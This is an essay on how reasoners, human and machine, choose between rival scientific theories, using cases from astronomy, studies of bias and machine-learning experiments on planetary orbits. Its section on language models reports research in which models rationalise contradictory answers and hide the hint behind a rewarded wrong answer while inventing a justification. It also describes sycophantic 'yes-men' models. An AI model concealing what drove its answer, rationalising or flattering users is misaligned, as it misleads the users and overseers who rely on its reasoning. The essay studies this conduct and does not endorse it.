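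In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the known planets did not fully explain the slow turning of the long axis of Mercury's orbit. It left 38 arcseconds per century unexplained (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then told him he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun. Le Verrier accepted it as a planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, in front of the Sun and during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

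In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried a different repair, suggesting that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He chose that number because it gives Mercury the right 43 arcseconds. But it would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's precise theory of the Moon's motion soon ruled out. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity gave the 43 arcseconds with no number to adjust.

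Le Verrier used the same method and skill to predict both Neptune and Vulcan, so nobody could have told from the quality of his reasoning which planet was real. Vulcan was a respectable hypothesis in 1859 because it predicted something astronomers could look for. It became a bad one as the searches failed and its supporters explained why nobody could see the planet.

Lakatos's test therefore yields a result late. He thought that scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme for a time, provided they admitted how badly it was doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a test with no time limit cannot guide scientists, because they can always wait a little longer. I think this objection has less force against a superintelligence than against a human, because some repairs can be ruled out using facts that people already have. A fast reasoner could check Hall's exponent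 against the Moon's motion almost at once, but thinking alone could not have shown whether Vulcan existed.

### Clavius and Riccioli

Clavius, who wrote the standard astronomy textbook of the late sixteenth century, dismissed Copernicus's success by arguing that true conclusions can follow from false premises. For example, if all fish are mammals and all whales are fish, then all whales are mammals. The reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true, although both premises are false.

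Clavius's logic is sound, but it applies equally to Ptolemy, whose premises could also be false and happen to give true results. Clavius partly conceded this in the passage Crupi quotes, where he says that Copernicus's success makes it "not absolutely certain" that the circles are arranged as Ptolemy thought. He could also change his mind about the details. In the last edition of his textbook, in 1611, he mentioned Galileo's telescopic discoveries and told astronomers to consider how to rearrange the heavens to account for them.

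Riccioli was a more formidable opponent. His *Almagestum Novum* (1651) runs to over 1,500 large pages and sets out 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* shows that he thought most of the arguments on both sides had good answers, and that he rejected some on his own side as ignorant. He relied on a few that he thought nobody had answered, above all the giant stars that heliocentrism seemed to require and the lack of any sign that the Earth spins. An 1824 article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* wrongly accused him of deciding the question by counting arguments.

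Riccioli was also a very careful experimenter. To time falling balls, he wanted a pendulum that swung exactly once per second. He and his fellow Jesuit Francesco Maria Grimaldi counted swings for six hours and got 21,706 instead of 21,600. Dissatisfied, he adjusted the pendulum and recruited nine Jesuits to count for a full day. At the tower in Bologna, some of them chanted musical notes in time with a faster pendulum while the balls fell.

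Riccioli used these measurements against Galileo. In his *Dialogue*, Galileo had suggested that a stone falling from a tower really moves in a circle at constant speed and only seems to accelerate. If he had been right, all natural motion would have been circular, and Copernicans would have had a physics in which the Earth's motion was natural too. Riccioli found that falling bodies accelerate far more than this idea allows, so on this point he did better science than Galileo, even though he was defending a false Earth-centred system.

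Galileo had also argued, from the example of a smoothly sailing ship, that no experiment could reveal the Earth's motion. Riccioli and Grimaldi saw that it matters that the Earth turns, while a ship travels in a straight line. *The Coriolis Effect Apparently Described in Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Arguments* translates their example. A cannon fires a ball of 60 or 80 pounds at a target 250 paces to the north, which it takes two seconds to reach. On a spinning Earth, the ground nearer the pole moves east more slowly than the ground under the cannon. The ball keeps the cannon's faster eastward motion, so it should land east of its target.

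The Jesuit astronomer Riccioli was right that a spinning Earth would deflect a cannonball. He believed that the best gunners could put a shot down the muzzle of an enemy's cannon. He argued that they would surely have noticed the deflection, and that since none had reported it, the Earth does not spin. *The Coriolis Effect Further Described in the Seventeenth Century* (2016) reports that another Jesuit, Claude Dechales, described the same deflection in 1674. The French physicist Gaspard-Gustave de Coriolis gave the mathematics only in 1835.

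According to Riccioli, one Copernican answer was that the sideways drift of the shot is too small to measure. He thought this a weak reply, but it was correct. The drift is the distance times the flight time times the Earth's rate of rotation times the sine of the latitude. If 250 paces is about 370 metres, the drift at the latitude of Bologna is 370 × 2 × 0.000073 × 0.7, or about 4 centimetres. An iron ball of 60 pounds is about 19 centimetres wide, so the shot would have missed by about a fifth of its own width, too little for any gunner of the time to notice.

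Riccioli's refutation of the moving Earth depended on an auxiliary assumption about gunners, and Copernicans saved their framework by denying it. But someone defending a false theory would also say that the effect is there but can't be seen. Copernicans could have done better by calculating how large the effect should be and proposing a test that could detect it. Newton did part of this in 1679, when he suggested to Robert Hooke that a bullet dropped from 20 or 30 yards should land slightly to the east. Hooke tried it without success. The expected drift over 25 yards in London is less than 2 millimetres. *Structure de l'univers* (2015) dates the first physical signs of the Earth's rotation to the 1730s, when French expeditions to Peru and Lapland measured the Earth's flattening at the poles.

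Kepler's own defence of heliocentrism was also flawed. An essay by Graney in Church Life Journal describes how Kepler accepted that the stars were giant. Since the night sky is dark, he reasoned, they must also be dim, so they could not be suns. He therefore dismissed Bruno's idea that the stars are other suns with other earths around them. Kepler had the right framework, but he reasoned well from a mistaken auxiliary assumption and rejected another correct idea.

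Historians disagree about why Riccioli argued as he did. In the nineteenth century, Jean Baptiste Delambre thought Riccioli was doing his duty as a Jesuit, and J. L. E. Dreyer later suspected Riccioli was a Copernican at heart. J. L. Heilbron says Riccioli's opposition to heliocentrism rested on faith, while Edward Grant thinks Riccioli presented the physical arguments in an unusually even-handed way. Hooke remarked in 1674 that Riccioli "seems to believe his own Arguments". The arguments are good on any of these accounts, so their quality is evidence of his ability but not of his goal.

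### Are abler people more biased?

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more leniently when it favours one's own side. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on whether intelligence makes this worse. In it, 1,111 American adults were given a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved, against 84 per cent of the others. But the cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest number in the table.

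Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. Their table compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and showed how many in each group had seen crime fall or rise. The correct reading for some participants was that the ban was associated with less crime, and for others that it was associated with more.

59 per cent of participants got the answer wrong. Numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using it, helped a good deal with the skin-cream table. Three-quarters of the most numerate tenth read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 57 per cent did when it was about guns. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

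Kahan and colleagues explain this by what prompts people to do the arithmetic. Even able people stop at the wrong answer that first comes to mind if it suits their side. When it doesn't, people look harder, and the able ones discover that the numbers support their side after all. This is close to what we would expect from the argument about epicycles, since people are using their ability to support whichever side they are already on.

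The result is less secure than its fame suggests. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with methods and analysis fixed in advance. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the replication, report in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021) that it did not reproduce the effect of numeracy. Others class its results as mixed.

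Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran a larger test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People showed a political bias, reading the table correctly 9 points more often when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them by about the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control alone, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and only 2 in the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

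The original experiment may also have measured the effect of people's prior beliefs, not just their political loyalty. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in which side they support. Someone who has read a lot of evidence that gun bans work may doubt a table that shows the opposite because of that evidence, not out of loyalty to a party. In three studies that separated the two influences, they found no sign that abler people were more swayed by their political identity, but fairly consistent signs that abler people relied more on their prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues later tested for this greater reliance on prior beliefs and did not find it.

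Riccioli was biased if he opposed the Copernicans because he was a Jesuit, but if he opposed them because he had good evidence that stars have a measurable width, he was reasoning much as he should have, from a false belief that almost every astronomer shared.

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak take a third view in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a review of many kinds of experiment. They conclude that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one study they describe, American students read that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, while about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on university entrance tests favoured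 their own country about as much as those with low scores.

Most of these findings suggest that people favour their own side and that intelligence does little to stop them, but the evidence that it makes them more biased is weak. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* adds that skill could help people to judge evidence objectively in some settings and to rationalise in others. So the human studies don't show that a superintelligence would be more stubborn than an ordinary astronomer, but they give no reason to expect that intelligence alone would make it fair.

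Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used the same kind of table to test ways of reducing the bias, this time with data on whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to fall back on their opinions when the right answer takes work, and this sort of work would take a superintelligence almost no effort. But nobody could have settled the dispute between Riccioli and the Copernicans by working out percentages.

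### Rationalisation by language models

The explanation for humans doesn't transfer directly to machines. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about gun control, but may lose friends, or even work, by disagreeing with everyone around them. A language model has no friends or job to lose, but its makers can give it a similar incentive by rewarding it for agreement. A user can also tell it which side to argue in a single sentence, and the same model will write a good case for Brahe and then an equally good one for Copernicus.

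In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Saloni Dash and colleagues gave Kahan's task to eight models, telling them to answer as people with various political and social identities. Models assigned a political identity were up to 90 per cent more likely to read the gun-control table correctly when the result suited that identity. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed. The study shows that an assigned identity can affect how models read numbers, but not that models favour a side without being assigned one.

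Models also rationalise when nobody has given them a side to defend. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes consistently answered yes to both, with plausible reasoning each time, although one of the answers had to be wrong. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. On this test the stronger models rationalised far less, contrary to what the argument about ingenious defenders would suggest.

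Capable models can still defend a wrong answer if their training rewards giving it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), trained models on questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models could have answered many of the questions correctly, but they learned to take the hint almost every time. In most of the settings, they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time, and they often made up a case for why the wrong answer was right.

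Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents 14 models with the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own partial answer. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could find the mistake but tended to carry on from what they had already said. Tsui suggests that the texts people write for training rarely show anyone making an error and then fixing it, whereas models that learn from whether their final answers are right also learn to correct themselves.

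All these models are now old, and stronger ones may behave differently. But if Tsui is right, what a system is rewarded for matters a great deal. An astronomical system that learned by checking its predictions against the sky would have good reason to drop a bad model of Mars. It would have no such reason to prefer a moving Earth, because Brahe's arrangement would earn the same reward as Copernicus's.

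## Whether training on human writing ties a system to the consensus

Language models learn from what people have written rather than by checking predictions against the sky. In the early seventeenth century, most writing about the heavens put the Earth at rest. Felin and Holweg (2024) use cases like this in *Theory Is All You Need* to argue that these models can restate what people already think but can't produce new knowledge.

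They imagine a language model in 1633 that has learned from every text published up to then. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns which words tend to occur together, and it answers by drawing likely words from those patterns.
2. Most texts available in 1633, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to Sacrobosco's popular textbook, supported a resting Earth.
3. The model can't experiment and doesn't reason, so the frequency of a claim is its only guide to whether the claim is true.
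4. If someone asked the model about Galileo, it would therefore reply that his view was delusional and had no basis in science.

Felin and Holweg add that the model would sooner have endorsed Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated readers, than Galileo's astronomy.

Felin and Holweg also think that new knowledge often begins with a mismatch between belief and evidence, which they call a data–belief asymmetry. Someone holds a belief ahead of the evidence, and the belief leads that person to experiments that supply the evidence. On the usual view of rationality, by contrast, the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley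 failed in front of a large audience in 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers succeeded. Felin and Holweg write that no rational Bayesian should have believed in powered flight. The Wrights believed in it anyway, and so worked out that they had to solve lift, propulsion and steering.

The example is weaker than it looks. LeConte's birds fly by muscle power, so their weights are poor evidence about a machine with an engine, and a better reasoner would have given his argument less credit. People could also work on flight without believing it was possible.

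The 1633 model also goes wrong differently from LeConte, because it counts mentions, while LeConte weighed evidence and still got the wrong answer. A system that stopped counting mentions could still make LeConte's kind of mistake.

### What predicting the next word rewards

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is the logarithm of one over the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

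Suppose that 99 books in 100 put the Earth at rest and the remaining one is by a Copernican. A model that followed only the overall frequency would give the Earth's motion a probability of 1 per cent whenever an author was about to state a view. In the Copernican's book, its loss would be 6.6 bits each time. A model that had worked out from the preceding pages that the author was a Copernican might give the same words 90 per cent, for a loss of 0.15 bits. So pre-training rewards a model for learning what Copernicans think and how they argue, not for agreeing with the majority. Predicting a Copernican's mistakes lowers the loss as much as predicting his discoveries, so pre-training doesn't reward being right either.

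There was plenty of Copernican writing to learn from. The Catholic Church suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 only until it was corrected, and published the corrections in 1620, although Felin and Holweg say that his work was "largely banned". Kepler's main works and Galileo's *Dialogue* were also in print. Minority views in old books had already helped Copernicus. His preface says that he searched ancient authors and found some who thought that the Earth moved, which counts against Wolf's description of him as proposing heliocentrism "despite all his training dataset".

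The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2025) points out that if a collection of texts contains both a claim and its denial, a model trained on them will answer according to how someone prompts it. Felin and Holweg are therefore probably right about how a model would answer a plain question. A model answering as a typical scholar of 1633 would say that the Earth stands still, because typical scholars said so.

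Hunter, in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, replies that a model's answer depends on how it is prompted. In 2024 he asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. He then told it that it was a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, and it suggested that a table might have some rudimentary form of awareness. Hunter counts this as a data–belief asymmetry. But the same instruction would also produce a case for astrology, and the model would have no more reason to believe one case than the other. His reply shows that a model can conceive of unpopular theories and argue for them, but it doesn't address the complaint that a model can't tell which of them deserve belief.

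### Evidence inside the texts

To judge between theories, a model needs better evidence than how often each one appears in its training text. The printed texts of 1633 contained observations and calculations as well as opinions, and predicting the observations and calculations takes some astronomy.

Suppose a book reports the position of Mars on a certain night to the nearest arcminute. If a model's rule for Mars can be wrong by 5 degrees either way, it has to spread its probability over about 600 values, and its loss on that number is about 9.2 bits. With a rule as good as Kepler's, wrong by at most 4 arcminutes either way, there are only about 8 values to cover and the loss falls to 3 bits. Next-word prediction therefore rewards discovering the ellipse. The reward is small, because observed positions made up a tiny share of printed words and most of Brahe's were still unpublished. It is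 also the same whether the Earth orbits the Sun or the Sun circles a stationary Earth, as long as the other planets follow ellipses around the Sun.

As evidence, a hundred commentaries that copy Ptolemy are much closer to one independent source than to a hundred. A model that predicts them well has to learn that they copy one another, because copied sentences are easy to predict. So it has the information needed to discount them, though pre-training gives it no particular reason to do so when someone asks what is true.

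Felin and Holweg deny that language models reason at all. They cite findings that models did much worse on familiar puzzles after small changes of wording. They also cite a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 so that memorised answers would be no help, which models of the time could not solve reliably. This second piece of evidence is out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model solved most of the original puzzles in December 2024. That result makes it hard to maintain that models only repeat what they have read, though it doesn't show that a model could have judged between Brahe and Copernicus. Felin and Holweg allow in a footnote that future systems might reason as people do.

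*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) contains a debate in which Felin repeated the argument, now citing models trained only on old texts. Felipe Csaszar, who studies business strategy, answered that people also learn only from the past. He thinks machines can find new ideas the way chess programs find new moves, by searching through enormous numbers of positions and roughly scoring them. In chess the score ultimately depends on who wins. An astronomer's machine would need some other way to score a theory, which is harder to supply.

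### Siding against Galileo in 1633

Felin and Holweg treat the model's verdict as a failure because Galileo turned out to be right. The Vatican Observatory piece accepts their picture of the evidence. It compares the word "delusional" with "foolish and absurd in philosophy", which is how the Inquisition's theological advisers described the idea of a stationary Sun in 1616. It ends with the joke that the Inquisition tried Galileo because its AIs recommended it.

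The comparison works against the thought experiment. Those advisers and the astronomers who disagreed with Galileo were all human, and none of them had learned by predicting words. Felin and Holweg compare a typical machine with an exceptional person, but even the exceptional people do badly on astrology, since Galileo and Kepler both cast horoscopes.

The verdict would have been an error of reasoning if the model had defended Ptolemy, because by 1633 the phases of Venus had ruled out his arrangement and Kepler's tables were more accurate than the older ones. A preference for Brahe's arrangement is easier to justify. In the worked example with made-up numbers, a reasoner who trusted Aristotle's physics gave the moving Earth a probability of about 18 per cent, and one who understood shared motion gave it 67 per cent. The model could reasonably have sided against Galileo, but neither figure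 is low enough to support the confidence implied by "delusional".

It could also have been right to reject some of Galileo's arguments. He thought that the Earth's motions cause the tides and regarded this as his best proof that the Earth moves, but his theory of the tides was wrong. His *Dialogue* also compares Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's and largely ignores Brahe's, which was by then the more serious rival.

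### Training on approval and on correct answers

After pre-training, developers train a model further by scoring whole answers. In one common method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the reward for training the first.

Training on human preferences can turn a majority into near unanimity. In the standard version, if a fraction p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, their scores differ by ln(p/(1 − p)). Training then multiplies the model's odds of giving A instead of B by exp(difference/β), where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If nine in ten astronomers prefer the answer that the Earth is at rest, the difference is ln 9, and with β at 0.25 the multiplier is 9⁴, or 6,561. A model that began with even odds would then give the Copernican answer about once in 6,600 attempts.

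The model may retain its information about Copernicus and still write an excellent defence of him on request, because the raters' preferences changed only how it answers when someone asks for its view. Hunter attributes the timid, deferential manner of many models to the standard instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Wolf, quoted in Fortune (2025), calls today's models "yes-men on servers" that rarely challenge assumptions.

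Agreeing with the user and agreeing with the experts are different faults, though. A flatterer would have told Galileo that the Earth moves and Riccioli that it doesn't. Which fault training encourages depends on who rates the answers and what they look for. Raters who checked the calculations in an answer would reward accuracy, which is better than either kind of agreement. Developers can also write rules on when a model may contradict official bodies.

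Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the raters with a program. The system makes many attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the system more likely to use the methods that led to right answers. If the task is to predict where Mars will be next month, the program checks the prediction against the planet's observed position, whatever most books say.

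Somebody still has to supply the correct answers. If they came from a textbook from 1600, the correct answer to "Does the Earth move?" would be no, and training would enforce the consensus more strictly than pre-training does. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, raises the same difficulty for business strategy. She says it isn't clear what correctly labelled examples would look like for decisions that depend on innovation.

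Hullman adds that these methods aren't designed to take a model far from what it learned in pre-training, because its behaviour then becomes less stable. A system also can't earn a reward for an answer it never tries. If it proposes an elliptical orbit once in a million attempts, and training allows ten thousand attempts, it has about a 1 per cent chance of ever proposing one during training. It would be much more likely to propose a moving Earth, since that idea was already in the books.

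### Theories that take centuries to check

Many people expect AI to be unusually good at science because scientific claims can be tested and reinforcement learning has worked so well in programming and mathematics. Patel objects that tests in those fields are quick, while tests of a major theory can take decades or centuries. Aristarchus's critics pointed out that they could see no parallax in the stars, and nobody measured any until 1838.

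Even after an experiment produces a result, people may not see what it means. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Physicists at the time took this as evidence against one theory of the ether. Patel credits Einstein with discarding the ether altogether.

Better measurements sometimes make a promising idea look worse. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but no chemical reaction could remove any, and a more precise measurement gave 35.46. Almost a century later, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. Each isotope's weight is close to a whole number.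 Any reward for fitting the measurements would have counted against Prout's idea for most of that time.

Tao told Patel that the worth of an idea also depends on what people later do with it. Base ten is useful largely because everyone uses it, and deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was long a niche subject. He doubts that anyone can grade a scientific achievement in isolation, so it may never be possible to train for such achievements the way developers train for small, well-defined problems.

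A training run lasts weeks or months, whereas Kepler's tables appeared 84 years after Copernicus's book and Bessel's parallax measurement 295 years after it. A system that has to earn its reward within the run can do so by reducing errors on existing observations, and the accepted model is usually the easiest place to start. Felin cites a similar finding from a 2025 study by Bonelli. Venture capitalists who adopted predictive software invested more in companies that resembled past successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally became enormous.

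The astronomers' record, however, supports quick rewards more than Patel suggests. In Brahe's notebooks, Copernicus's theory usually predicted the longitudes of the outer planets more accurately than Ptolemy's, so a reward for predicting those would have favoured Copernicus's tables straight away. Kepler could also test each new arrangement quickly against observations that Brahe had already made. Patel himself compares Kepler to a language model at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random, with good data to separate the good guesses from the bad.

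Much of the delay was also specific to human astronomers. Kepler's law of 1619 fits the distances that Copernicus had printed in 1543, so a faster reasoner could have avoided most of that 76-year delay. It would still have had to wait for instruments that could measure parallax, although it might have found other evidence sooner.

Patel concludes that a society of AI scientists would need members who have their own biases and stick to unpopular research programmes for decades. This resembles the data–belief asymmetry, and here too pursuing a theory is different from believing it. Human scientists may need an unreasonable amount of faith to spend a career on a theory with poor prospects. A machine could assign one copy of itself to Ptolemy's theory, another to Brahe's and a third to Copernicus's, and none would have to overestimate its theory's chances.

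### Rewards that look further ahead

Developers could also try to reward the qualities that made Copernicus's framework fruitful before anyone could confirm it. One candidate is compression, which a theory achieves if it and its remaining errors together take less space to write down than the data did. Pre-training already rewards compression, since a model's total penalty in bits is the length to which it could shrink the text, but what it compresses is mostly wording.

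A reward for compressing only the planets' directions would leave Brahe and Copernicus tied, as Solomonoff induction would. To break the tie, the system would have to compress data on several subjects together, such as the planets, the Moon and falling bodies. One law of gravity covers all of them if the Earth moves, while Brahe's arrangement requires an additional force.

Another possibility is to reward predictions in new domains, so that a formula fitted to six planets gets no reward until it also works for a seventh. This would have eliminated the polynomial that Myrvold and Harper tested against Uranus. But Tao's example of Bode's law, which he calls a numerical fluke, shows that a coincidence can pass the same test. In the late eighteenth century Johann Bode promoted a rule that places the planets beyond Mercury at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ Earth–Sun distances, with n counting up from 0 at Venus.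 Uranus, discovered in 1781, lies at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6. In 1801 an astronomer found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at 2.8, where the rule had left a vacant place between Mars and Jupiter. The rule failed only in 1846, 65 years after the discovery of Uranus, when Neptune turned up at 30.1 instead of 38.8.

Long-range forecasts are harder to get right by luck. An error of 1 arcminute a year in a planet's average speed is too small to notice in the first year, but it adds up to more than one and a half degrees after a century. A developer could test such forecasts without waiting a century by training the system on observations made before 1500 and having it predict those made by 1600, or work backwards to the Babylonian eclipses that Ptolemy recorded.

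*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes modern tests on the same principle, in which researchers ask models about events that happened after their training data ended. It also explains why agreement with experts is a poor substitute. An earlier study found a correlation of 52 per cent between models' and venture capitalists' assessments of new companies, but that doesn't show whether either group was right. Csaszar wants to build rewards of this sort for business strategy and proposes using both forecasting tests and ratings by human experts, though in 1633 such ratings would have favoured the consensus.

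### Limits that don't depend on training

Common opinion influences today's systems, and approval amplifies that influence, because of how developers build them. The best thinkers of 1633 could distinguish an argument from a repeated claim, so a system that judged theories by counting mentions wouldn't be a superintelligence. A system that could judge theories well might still repeat the consensus in public if its developers had rewarded it for doing so.

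Some researchers want to move away from human writing altogether. rustj's *The Shape of the Ask* reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, a Go program, thinks dependence on human data limits language models. Silver expects the next major advance to come from systems that learn by acting, through trial and error. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that can't act on the world can't discover anything new about it. But he argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model could learn to predict the right next action the same way it learns to predict the next word. Such a system could have found in 1633 that the Earth turns by hanging a pendulum in a tall enough room.

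However, no amount of practice at predicting the planets would have shown whether Brahe or Copernicus was right, and a system that learns without human teachers can still be misled by evidence. Even if it had never read Aristotle, it would have seen bright stars that appeared about two arcminutes wide and had to explain their apparent size.

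## What machines have done with the astronomers' problem

Several research groups have given machines planetary positions, but no books, to see whether they produce anything like Copernicus's or Newton's theory. The best-known attempt is SciNet, a neural network designed by physicists at ETH Zürich. A neural network is a program with many numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs match the right answers. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether the theories in our textbooks are the most natural way to explain the data, or just the ones that followed most easily from earlier theories. They tried SciNet on four problems, including the motion of Mars.

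### SciNet and its two angles

SciNet receives the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth on some date. Its first part turns these into two hidden numbers, its second part updates the numbers week by week, and its third part turns each updated pair back into directions. Training compares these directions with the correct ones, which came from a simulation in which the Earth and Mars go round the Sun in circles at constant speed. The simulation covered Copernicus's lifetime in 3,665 weekly observations, and SciNet had to predict up to 50 weeks ahead.

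Iten and colleagues allowed the second part to do only one thing, which was to add a fixed amount to each hidden number every week. Mars's direction from the Earth can't be one of those numbers, because it changes at an uneven rate and sometimes goes backwards. Seen from the Sun, however, the simulated Earth advances by 6.90 degrees every week and the simulated Mars by 3.67. These two angles satisfy the rule, and so does any sum of fixed multiples of them. After training, SciNet's hidden numbers were sums of exactly this kind. Its typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. (Kepler gave up on his best circle-based model over a tenth of that.)

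Iten and colleagues describe this as a switch to a heliocentric representation, made from data that contain only what an observer on Earth sees. They also acknowledge that the researcher has to choose what counts as a good representation. Their choice was close to Copernicus's principle that heavenly bodies turn at constant speeds, and they tested it on a simulated sky where that principle is exactly true. Mars was also a convenient planet because a line of sight from Earth crosses an outer planet's orbit only once, so the two directions on a single date fix where Mars is. A line of sight to Venus usually crosses its orbit twice, so one date would not have been enough.

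The larger problem is that these angles fit Ptolemy's system as well as Copernicus's, because the simple versions of both add up the same two circular motions. A follower of Ptolemy could have read SciNet's hidden numbers as the deferent and epicycle, and Brahe could have read them as the Sun's motion round the Earth and Mars's motion round the Sun.

SciNet split the irregular motion of Mars into two steady rotations. Greek astronomers had done the same before Ptolemy, and most of them thought the Earth was at rest.

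### Later versions

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, dropped the rule about fixed amounts. They assumed only that the hidden numbers obey some differential equation, a rule that gives each number's rate of change from the current values. They used the same simulated observations and tried one to four hidden numbers. One was far too few. Three or four gave slightly smaller errors than two, but they chose two on the principle that a theory should use no more concepts than it needs. The trained network's hidden numbers were again combinations of the two Sun-centred angles, and the rates of change it learned were constant.

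This result is better than SciNet's because constant speed came from the training, not the design. It is also a little puzzling, because the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth obey a differential equation too. On any date they fix where the Earth and Mars are, and so how the directions will change next. That equation is complicated, but the stated assumption allows it, so something else must have led the network to the simple one. The reason may be a penalty that Li, Gu and Wu added to keep the hidden numbers independent of one another, or constants may just be easier for a network to learn. Either way, the network found the same pair of rotations, which all three arrangements of the heavens share.

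A similar doubt applies to *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets* (2021), which describes a network trained on Earth-centred positions. The Sun's position was crucial to the accuracy of the network's predictions for new cases, and the authors took this as a hint that the solar system is heliocentric. But Ptolemy's rules tie every planet's motion to the Sun's, so he would have expected the same result.

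In *Celestial Machine Learning*, Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce Kepler's discovery instead. They extended AI Feynman, a program that searches for formulas that fit data, so that it could find a Sun-centred description of Mars, detect that the orbit lies in a plane, and arrive at the ellipse. Replacing circles with an ellipse is a real advance in describing the planets, but describing Mars from the Sun is only a change of viewpoint, which Brahe's system also allows.

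### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Newton's argument did the most to defeat Brahe's system, and it depends on forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a machine that predicts orbits well has learned those forces. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences, each describing a solar system with up to ten planets. The data gave two-dimensional positions with the Sun at the centre, so the model was given Copernicus's arrangement from the start.

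The model learned to predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether gravity lay behind these predictions by checking how the model generalised from a few examples. A physicist who knows Newton's law and sees a few values of the force on a planet can work out the rest. They trained the model further on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the others badly. They then repeated the test with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used a search program to find a formula that described the model's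 answers. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance from the Sun.

The model failed at a task that was possible. A method that only averaged the two most similar known cases did well when given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search program recovered Newton's law from that method's answers on all five samples. In the simulation, a planet's own mass affects the force on it but not its orbit, so the model couldn't have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data.

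The safer conclusion from the five formulas, however, is that the model could predict positions without any general way to calculate forces. They don't show that the model had adopted them as theories, because a search program has to return some formula, and if the model's answers are poor, the formula will be too.

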